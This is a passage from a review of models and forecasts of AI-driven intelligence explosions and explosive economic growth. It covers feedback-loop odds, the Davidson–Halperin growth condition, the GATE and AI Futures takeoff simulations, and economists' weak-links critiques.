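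| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds of acceleration | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and other software | About three months to train a leading system | About 50% | 10^13 |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Many months to print a new stock of chips | About 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 10^5, or 10^14 using all the Sun's energy |

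The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, unless raw materials run short. If the robots also improve their own design even slightly, each doubling takes less time than the last. Chip technology could also accelerate, because doubling research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar.

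The software loop is likely to come first because AI companies already have the data and direct access to their own work. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge that engineers pass on in person. Automating factories requires capable robots, and robotics has progressed more slowly. Since the later loops would probably add to the earlier ones, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect one of three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An "AI-technology" explosion adds chip technology, which raises the odds of acceleration to about 75%, and a "full-stack" explosion also adds chip production, which raises them to about 90%. These odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

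The kind of explosion would also affect who gains power. A software explosion would probably favour whoever owned the leading algorithms and chips, most likely in the United States. An explosion that also depended on better chips would need suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion could give a larger role to China and the Gulf states.

### A condition for explosive growth

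Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combined these loops with investment in a single model. They call growth explosive if it is faster than exponential, so their definition sets no minimum growth rate. It occurs when

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of workers' tasks that AI has taken over: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in all other research. Each β measures diminishing returns in its field, and 1−α is labour's share of income.

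The amount of AI labour depends on the quality of software, the quality of chips and the number of chips that the economy can afford. Each term in the sum can be understood as one way that a 1% increase in AI labour leads to further increases.

- **Software research, f_S/β_S.** Research effort rises by f_S per cent, which in the long run improves software by f_S/β_S per cent. The same chips can then run more AI workers.
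- **Hardware research, f_H/β_H.** Better chips run more AI workers for the same money.
- **Production, f_Y.** More AI labour raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. Once that capital is in place, output is f_Y per cent higher, and spending on chips can rise by the same percentage.
- **General research, f_A/((1−α)β_A).** Technology improves by f_A/β_A per cent. Dividing by labour's share again accounts for the extra capital that higher output pays for.

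If the four effects add up to more than 1%, the original increase produces a larger one, and growth accelerates. Without the software and hardware terms, this condition is equivalent to the one Aghion and colleagues derived, because α in their version already includes automated production tasks.

Davidson and colleagues set β at 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general technology. With a labour share of 0.6, full automation contributes 1 in production, 1 in software research, 5 in hardware research and 0.54 in general research. The thresholds can be calculated from these values by division.

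| Sectors in which AI takes over an equal share of tasks | Sum if automation is complete | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| Production and general research | 1.54 | 65% |
| General research only | 0.54 | Impossible |

The low thresholds therefore come mostly from hardware. If AI automated neither software nor hardware research, it would have to take over about two thirds of all other work. Fully automating software research alone puts growth exactly at the borderline, much as Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of r did, and any automation elsewhere would push it past that point.

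Automating one hardware research task has the same effect in the condition as automating five production tasks or about nine general research tasks. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give a ratio of about ten for production, but the condition yields a ratio that high only for general research. They add that growth rises sharply as the economy nears the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate.

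This happens because each round's effects feed into the next. When the sum is 0.5, 1% more AI labour leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. When it is 0.9, the total is 10%. Economic growth could therefore rise sharply without ever becoming explosive. Conversely, Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above the threshold might need many decades to approach infinite output.

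### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues estimated how fast an explosion could be by running a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI progress. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and the other three sectors are 5% automated.

For this case, the sum in the condition is 1.33. Software research contributes 1, hardware research 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03. Hardware research therefore accounts for about three quarters of the excess over 1, although AI does only 5% of hardware research tasks.

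The result also depends on software already being at the borderline. If β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, a value well within the range of existing estimates, software would contribute only 0.67 and the sum would fall just below 1. Growth would then be faster than today but would not explode.

Another problem is that the condition has no separate term for the computing power used in experiments. With the one-third weight for labour used earlier and an elasticity of substitution of 1, the sum would drop from 1.33 to about 0.88 if better software did not reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but would stay at 1.33 if it reduced that need in proportion.

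Physical limits would also slow growth before the simulated singularity, though perhaps only very late. The limits that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate allow effective compute to grow by a factor of about 10^24 without energy from space.

### Automation has to outrun the bottlenecks

The 13% threshold depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between the tasks that AI does and the tasks that people do. At that elasticity, if AI does 13% of the tasks in a sector, multiplying AI labour by a thousand has the same effect as multiplying all labour by 2.5, and multiplying AI labour by a million has the same effect as multiplying all labour by 6. The effect has no upper limit. If the elasticity is 0.5, however, unlimited AI labour would raise the sector's effective labour by at most 32%, even after the workers it replaces move to the remaining tasks.

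Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter. They use the term "endogenous dampening" to describe how rapid growth in AI labour reduces the effect of adding more. They cite a 2026 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which argues that these bottlenecks would restrain explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

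The equations of Aghion and colleagues show how fast AI would have to take over tasks for more AI labour to keep raising output by the same percentage. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, AI does half of the tasks in a sector, and 1% more AI labour raises the sector's output by 0.5%. If AI labour per person then grows a hundredfold while AI still does only half of the tasks, 1% more AI labour raises output by only about 0.01%. To keep the effect at 0.5%, AI would have to do 91% of the tasks by then, and 99% after another hundredfold increase.

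Each hundredfold increase in AI labour thus requires the share of tasks left to people to fall about tenfold. In an explosion these increases come faster and faster, so automation has to speed up as well. Automation at a steady pace leads only to steady exponential growth. If AI takes over a tenth of the remaining research tasks each year, the same equations give growth in research effort of about 20% a year, even with a constant number of researchers. That would be far faster than population growth allows.

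The explosion therefore depends on how quickly AI learns to do the hardest tasks, which the condition takes as given. Aghion and colleagues set the pace of automation outside their model because they had no strong basis for choosing one. More AI research might speed up automation, but the last tasks may remain because they are hard to automate. In hardware, these might include repairing delicate equipment or diagnosing faults on a production line, and a small share of such work could delay the rest.

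### Chip factories and future returns to hardware research

The low β for hardware comes from a period when chips improved extraordinarily quickly. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect returns to fall as chips approach physical limits. They also note that the figure of five doublings counts all research inputs, while an AI workforce adds only thinking. Laboratories would still need equipment and physical tests.

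Their own estimate of the limits suggests that β cannot stay at 0.2 for long. A millionfold improvement in chip technology is about 20 doublings. When β is 0.2, each doubling of research inputs produces five of these, so inputs would have to double only four times, or grow 16-fold, to reach that limit. An explosion driven by rapid growth in AI labour could increase inputs that much quickly.

The table shows how a higher β for hardware changes the results when the other values stay the same.

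| β for hardware | Equal automation in all four sectors | Hardware research only | Sum in the six-year case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 20% | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 40% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 28% | 100% | 1.13 |
| 2 | 33% | Impossible | 1.10 |

Even if β rises tenfold, the six-year case stays above the threshold, but much closer to it, so the explosion would take longer. If software is less favourable, the sum can fall below the threshold. With β at 1.25 for software and 1 for hardware, it is about 0.93.

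The condition also leaves out construction times, since it concerns the long-run strength of the loops and includes no delays. If a new chip factory took two years to build, companies could build only three generations of factories in six years, each using what they had learned from the one before. By Ord's argument about minimum round lengths, a loop that required new factories could not reach infinity at a finite date unless construction times kept shrinking towards zero.

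This constraint is less severe at first because existing factories can begin printing a new chip design within weeks. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate, however, that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. AI could therefore benefit from better designs long before it built any factories. Greatly increasing the number of chips would take longer, as would adopting manufacturing methods that need new equipment.

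Investment may also be unable to keep expanding as quickly as it has recently. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Davidson and colleagues. World output has grown by only a few per cent a year, so companies have kept up this pace only by spending a growing share of output on chips. That share cannot rise forever. Once it levels off, computing power can grow only as fast as output and chip quality allow, unless chips become cheaper in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that shortages of electricity or capital could slow the growth of computing power. A temporary slowdown would delay an explosion without changing whether the sum is above 1, but a lasting shortage of electricity would weaken the investment loop.

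## Simulations of the path from partial to full automation

An economy that meets the condition for explosive growth can still take decades to grow that fast. To estimate the timing, modellers start from today's computing power, spending and AI abilities, then calculate year by year how many tasks AI can do and how much that speeds up further progress.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson published a simulation of this kind in 2023 for the funder Open Philanthropy. He built on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing power needed to train human-level AI and forecast when better algorithms and larger training runs would make it possible. Cotra assumed that algorithms and hardware would improve at steady rates. Davidson made those rates depend on research spending, using equations like Jones's, and had AI do part of the research before it could do all of it.

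Davidson's median estimate was that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 arithmetic operations to train with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of these tasks would need 10,000 times less computation, and he interpolated the requirements for the shares in between. Takeoff is the time effective compute takes to grow 10,000-fold, which is 5.7 years at fivefold growth a year and two years at hundredfold growth. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed fivefold a year and could reach a hundredfold, because spending would rise once AI was clearly valuable and because AI would do some of the research. His cautious guess was that AI able to do 20% of the economy's tasks would make AI research 1.3 times as fast. In the simulation, AI's help with research shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

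The size of the gap matters most, and the evidence on it conflicts. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of human tasks, a model three times as large, which takes about ten times the computing power to train, might cross the whole gap. This argument treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI is much better at some tasks than others. Davidson noted that the training needed to solve different language benchmarks appears to vary by a factor of about 10,000, and the tasks in a whole economy are more varied than benchmarks. People have also automated perhaps 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, mostly in farming, with machines that were far from able to do the rest.

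The table shows Davidson's probabilities for the length of takeoff, assuming full automation arrives by 2100. The last column covers tasks in AI research instead of the whole economy.

| Takeoff takes less than | Requirement of 10^36 (his median) | Requirement of 10^31 | AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

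A lower training requirement makes takeoff faster because it brings full automation closer to the point where AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. The AI of 2023 was far from that point, so if full automation was not very far away either, the two milestones had to be close together. Takeoff looks slower when Davidson counts only research tasks, because he expected AI to automate AI research first. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing a larger share of AI research.

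If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a faster takeoff means full automation arrives later. In Davidson's model, a takeoff that is two years shorter delays full automation by about three years, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives five years later and has less time to help with research.

Davidson described his probabilities as "very much in flux", and his model's dates now look too late. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his original settings put full automation around 2040, but with later data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. His probabilities for the length of takeoff are harder to check, because nobody measures what share of tasks AI could do.

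### GATE and the forward-looking planner

Whereas Davidson forecast how fast investment would grow, Epoch AI's *GATE* calculates it by assuming that a benevolent planner runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides computing power between training larger systems, which can do more tasks, and running "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can already do. The planner aims to maximize households' benefit from consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much automation each increase in computing power will bring.

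The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on the effective compute behind the leading system, C:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

Here f₀ is the share that AI can do at the start, C₀ is the effective compute at which this share begins to rise, and T is the amount needed for full automation. If T is 10,000 times C₀, as in Davidson's central estimate, and f₀ is close to zero, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 25 percentage points to the share. Extra computing power at run time can partly replace training. By default, running a system with 100 times the computing power extends its abilities as much as training it with ten times more.

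AI may be able to do a task long before there is enough computing power for it to do much of that task. Under GATE's default values, a digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. The world had about 10^28 operations a year available for running AI at the start of 2025, enough for 10 trillion workers on the easiest tasks but only 10,000 on the hardest. Chips and software therefore have to improve a great deal before full automation adds much labour. GATE also assumes that expanding the chip supply quickly costs much more than expanding it slowly, and that 30% of the stock wears out each year.

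Even so, world output in the simulations grows at 2 to 20 times its historical rate of about 3% a year during automation. Under cautious assumptions, the economy can still build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that annual growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. It exceeds 30%, their threshold for explosive growth, when AI has automated 50–70%.

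These results are surprising because GATE includes bottlenecks. Its default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. At that value, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks would raise the economy's effective labour at most 2.5-fold, even if all displaced workers moved to other tasks. This limit rises to nearly sixfold when AI does half the tasks and about 350-fold when it does 90%. Growth of 20% a year at 30% automation can therefore last only if AI keeps taking over new tasks, and in GATE, AI can eventually take over every task.

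Potlogea and Ho tried three changes that might slow growth. The planner underestimated the benefits of research, the planner believed there was a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers could not change jobs. With all three changes, output still grew by 12% a year at 40% automation, and growth became explosive near full automation.

GATE's predictions for AI investment do not match real data. It puts the optimal level for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, while the largest announced project at the time, OpenAI's Stargate, was worth $500 billion over several years. Accounting for uncertainty about automation and the undervaluing of research lowers the figure only to 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho think the world may be investing too little, since full automation could replace labour that earns about $50 trillion a year. But they acknowledge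 that investors may see obstacles the model omits, and they cannot identify the main cause of the mismatch. They also consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Rapid investment drives much of the growth, so a large error in investment makes the early growth forecasts less reliable too.

Epoch AI warns that GATE's results depend on its assumptions and are not the organisation's own forecasts. Some results may come from errors in the numerical search for the best plan, so Epoch AI advises users to change the inputs slightly and see whether a strange result persists. GATE overestimates growth by assuming that AI can replace people in physical work without robots, but it also underestimates growth by leaving out progress in other technologies. It cannot represent the usual kind of software intelligence explosion, because research in GATE requires money, and software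 can therefore become hundreds of times as efficient in a year only if the economy grows by more than about 1,000%.

### The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This AI can do all of the company's coding as well as its best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) took that date as given and held training compute fixed. They estimated a median of about one year from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, with wide error margins.

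They divided the path to superintelligence into milestones. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help, and how much faster research would go with the AI available at the start and end of the step. A simulation then converted human research time into calendar time. For example, if people would need ten years for a step, and AI's speed-up grows from 5-fold to 20-fold during it, by the same percentage with each unit of progress, the step takes about 13 months.

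The results depend on the speed-ups, which the forecasters had to guess because no such AI existed. Their settings also implied a return to research between about 1.6 and 2.8, so each doubling of research speed took roughly 30% less time than the last. Most of this range lies above the 0.5 to 2 that Eth and Davidson estimated with hardware held fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived their values from their own guess of how long the first step would take.

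### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, replaced these calculations with one model that covers both the arrival of automated research and the takeoff that follows. It has five main milestones:

- An automated coder can replace a project's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher also matches the project's best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, which makes human researchers unnecessary.
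- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the best human researcher by twice as much as the best is ahead of the median.
- A "top-human-expert-dominating" AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

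The model estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons and adjusting it for AI's help with research and for changes in the growth of staff and computing power. After that, improvements in coding help less and less because a company's computing power for experiments is limited. Further acceleration then depends mainly on "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, design the right experiments and learn from the results, because better taste gets more progress out of each experiment.

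Taste alone can sustain an acceleration if it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. This requires m > β, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Each doubling of research speed then takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. With Lifland's median values of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone is not enough. But 38% of his simulations accelerate, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as sharp as in the AI 2027 model.

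Takeoff can still be quick in the other simulations, because companies keep adding computing power. In Lifland's median simulation, superintelligence arrives five years after the automated coder. The model gives a 26% chance that this takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. Lifland then raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His own median is two years and Kokotajlo's is one and a half. Their judgement has therefore changed the forecast more than one would expect from the model's precise figures.

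The main weakness is the evidence on taste, which nobody has measured directly over several generations of AI. The forecasters instead estimated m from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. They also had to estimate how much more progress a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff than for predicting when the automated coder will arrive, and he thinks disputes over how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than the exact inputs.

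In the model, as in Davidson's, early automation tends to come with a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo also questions this pattern, suggesting that a later takeoff might be extremely fast because the world would have built up far more computing power by then.

### How the forecasters revised their dates

With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than one version of the AI 2027 model had. The AI Futures Project attributes the change more to corrections to the method than to new evidence about AI.

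| Reason for the change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
| Growth in staff and computing power is slower | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mainly the time-horizon trend | About 1 year |

The two-year correction had several causes. The old model left out diminishing returns, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. As a result, if AI doubled research productivity, software improved twice as fast forever, no matter how much harder it became to find new ideas. A programming error also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all of the coding.

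The new model gave only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date. Lifland noted that his own median forecast in April 2025 was 2030, later than the old model's, because he expected that model to contain unknown mistakes. He thought this caution had been right. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that helped write the original timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

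AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that the dates soon moved earlier again. The table shows the two forecasters' median dates for AI that can fully automate coding. The April 2025 figures are for the superhuman coder, which must be more efficient than an automated coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
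| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Both forecasters' estimates ended close to where they started, although the model behind them had changed a great deal. A shift of about a year and a half in one quarter shows how uncertain the medians are. At the end of 2025, Lifland's 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

### The dispute over fitting a curve to time horizons

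The most disputed assumption is the shape of the time-horizon trend. The AI Futures Project prefers a curve on which each doubling is easier than the last. Kokotajlo argues that AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so he concludes that the trend must eventually bend upwards or jump.

Small differences in the shape of the time horizon's growth curve have large effects on the forecast date of an automated coder. Suppose the time horizon is now one hour and the next doubling takes five months. The table shows how long it would take to reach three possible requirements for an automated coder.

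| Each doubling takes | One working month | 100 working years | Tasks of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.3 years | 3.5 years | 4.2 years |
| The same time | 3.1 years | 7.3 years | Never |
| 10% more time than the last | 4.3 years | 18 years | Never |

If each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the date at which the curve reaches infinity does not depend on today's time horizon. It would be 4.2 years away even if AI could manage only one-minute tasks. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, when it ought to depend more on evidence about AI's present abilities. The AI Futures Model measures doublings by the effective compute they require instead of by time, so its dates also depend on how fast companies add computing power, but the problem is similar.

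METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model for its sensitivity to the input that controls whether time-horizon doublings get easier. Changing only this input can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the input's value, and that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up research would give a narrower range. METR's own model doesn't use time horizons, but it treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it forecasts when AI will automate research but not how fast takeoff will be afterwards.

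The forecasters had accepted much of this. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland revised the original model in May 2025 after early feedback and added an analysis of how much the curve's shape mattered. The changes lengthened his forecast noticeably, but not by much. In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend and would prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, if good measurements existed. He also tested a purely exponential curve, which delayed his date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the exponential curve gave 2030.

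Kokotajlo's argument about infinity is a reason to expect the trend to depart from an exponential curve eventually, but it does not establish when or how gradually. The recent acceleration does not settle this either, because he thought the more likely explanation was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace once it used most of their training compute.

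### Comparing the models

The models' takeoff lengths are not directly comparable because takeoff starts and ends at different points in each. Davidson's takeoff ends with full automation of cognitive tasks, and he expected superintelligence to follow within another year. The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence. GATE has no milestone beyond human-level AI.

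| Model | Main things held fixed | Main things that vary | Stated length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Training requirements and the 20%–100% gap within each run | Investment, hardware, software, AI's share of research | Median of about 3 years, from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
| *GATE* | The set of tasks, technology outside AI | Investment, chips, software, share of tasks automated | No single figure; faster growth develops over roughly a decade |
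| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Training compute, arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027 | Research speed-up at each milestone | Median of about 1 year, from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project | No automation of chip design or production, data progress in step with algorithms | Computing power, staff, coding ability, research taste | Median of 5 years in Lifland's simulations, from automated coder to superintelligence; 1.5 to 2 years in the forecasters' own judgement |

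## From capable AI to economic growth

An economist can expect rapid AI progress but only modest economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists and forecasters. They disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they held different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

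### Adding up the tasks

The simplest way to estimate AI's effect on productivity is to multiply the share of output it affects by the cost saving. If AI makes tasks worth 10% of output 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 2% fewer resources, so productivity rises by about 2%. This method comes from a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten and holds for small changes in an efficient economy.

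*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, estimates that AI will raise US productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. It starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks in the US economy, and assumes that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. It takes a 27% saving in labour costs from trials of AI in writing and customer support. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives the productivity gain of about 0.7%.

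Each input is open to challenge. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the trials used chatbots from 2023 or earlier. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Karger and colleagues report their estimate as 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. A gap that large can arise without a radically different view of AI, since doubling each of Acemoglu's three inputs would multiply his result by eight, to nearly 0.6 points.

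A later study for Anthropic changed more than the inputs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, separate what AI can do from how often people use it. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of the work people did in 2024, performs 40% of the instances of those tasks, and cuts the cost of each instance by 36%, or 0.45 in logarithms. Labour earns 60% of income, so the productivity gain is

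0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. Output rises by much more than that, 8.3%, because machines take over some of the work and the economy builds more of them. The capital stock ends up about 14% larger than it would be without AI, which accounts for most of the difference. Comparing Acemoglu's 0.7% with a forecast for total output therefore exaggerates how far apart the two are.

All these figures describe a one-time rise in the level of output, spread over several years. Growth stays higher only if AI keeps taking over tasks, keeps getting cheaper at the tasks it already does, or speeds up research.

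### Weak links and falling prices

Hulten's shortcut is inaccurate for large changes, because a task that becomes very cheap makes up only a small share of total costs. Suppose AI makes tasks worth 20% of output unlimited and free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output rises by only 25% if the amounts of the other tasks stay the same. If the workers and machines that AI replaces move to the remaining tasks, output rises by 56%.

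The table shows what happens on the way to that limit, assuming the replaced workers and machines do move. The last column is for an elasticity of 1, at which the tasks keep their 20% share of spending however cheap they become.

| Fall in the cost of the tasks | Their share of spending afterwards | Rise in output, elasticity 0.5 | Rise in output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7.3% | 34% | 58% |
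| 100-fold | 2.4% | 49% | 151% |
| 10,000-fold | 0.2% | 55% | 531% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 56% | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the first hundredfold fall in cost raises output by about half. A second hundredfold fall adds less than 5%, because by then people spend so little on these tasks that further savings hardly help.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". His main example is computing. A desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. Computers are everywhere, but their prices have fallen so fast that information technology still accounts for only a few per cent of US output. Software alone is about 2%, so by the 25% calculation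 above, unlimited software would make the US only about 2% richer.

Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise US growth above the roughly 2% rate of the past 150 years. But the vast majority of weak links would have to be removed first, so the largest gains would come late.

To try to put dates on this, Jones and Christopher Tonetti first estimated how much automation has contributed to past growth, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They found that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task, so automating a task raises productivity gradually, as the machines improve. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

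They then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. This happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

Those two results are so far apart that the weak-links argument settles little by itself. The historical estimates are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call "heroic", and they label the paper preliminary. Their elasticity is even lower than 0.5, while Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. With an elasticity above 1, the cheap tasks would take a growing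 share of spending and the ceiling would disappear.

### When no task needs people

Weak links slow growth only while some tasks depend on people. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed the theoretical models of what happens once no tasks do. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the review, AI that automates both production and research could make growth hyperbolic or "double-exponential", meaning that the growth rate rises exponentially. The explosion condition that Korinek later derived with Davidson and others belongs to this family of models.

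*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2024), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes the most detailed case for taking such models seriously. Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether AI could raise growth about tenfold, and gave three reasons why it might. The economy could reinvest its output in AI workers as well as in machines. The AI workforce could expand very quickly. Automating many tasks within a short period would also produce a burst of output. They then examined nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what its owners want, and judged that most probably would not be decisive.

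They still put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at only about 50%, conditional on someone developing AI that can broadly replace human labour. The unconditional odds must be lower, and the 2100 date leaves three quarters of a century to automate the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation is consistent with that forecast. The two pairs largely agree on the end point but disagree about how long the hardest tasks will take to automate.

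Critics of the weak-links view focus on this point. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to arrive earlier, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considered. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take production bottlenecks. Historical data cannot settle the question because they come from machines that each replaced people at a few tasks. A general-purpose AI might remove many bottlenecks at once, or it might leave a few that are hard to remove.

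### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas challenge the shorter-term growth predictions common in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and one of the company's researchers had advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas agree that AI capabilities are exploding, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast.

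One recommendation is to think about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that doubles its income in 15 years grows by an average of 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. Growth would also take time to speed up. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling output by the fifteenth would require about 6% a year for the remaining ten.

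Moll and Imas readily concede that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace labour. In their view, double-digit growth in practice requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to goods that still need human contact, untidy human jobs or scarce materials.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
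- Cyberattacks carried out with AI do not destroy much economic value.
- Automated research makes technology itself improve explosively.

The second item is the weak-links argument from the customer's side. A few years of very fast growth do not seem to require every item to hold. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, growth reaches 15% a year through a rapid transfer of office work to machines, even though AI does no physical work and automated research adds less than 1% to output per worker. Sustaining double-digit growth for decades, however, would require new tasks to automate or much faster technological progress.

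Moll and Imas have also bet that real US output per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such growth. At those odds, betting on it makes money on average only if its probability exceeds 20%. Moll and Imas would win even if growth reached 12%, so the bet tests the boldest predictions but not the 4–5% baseline.

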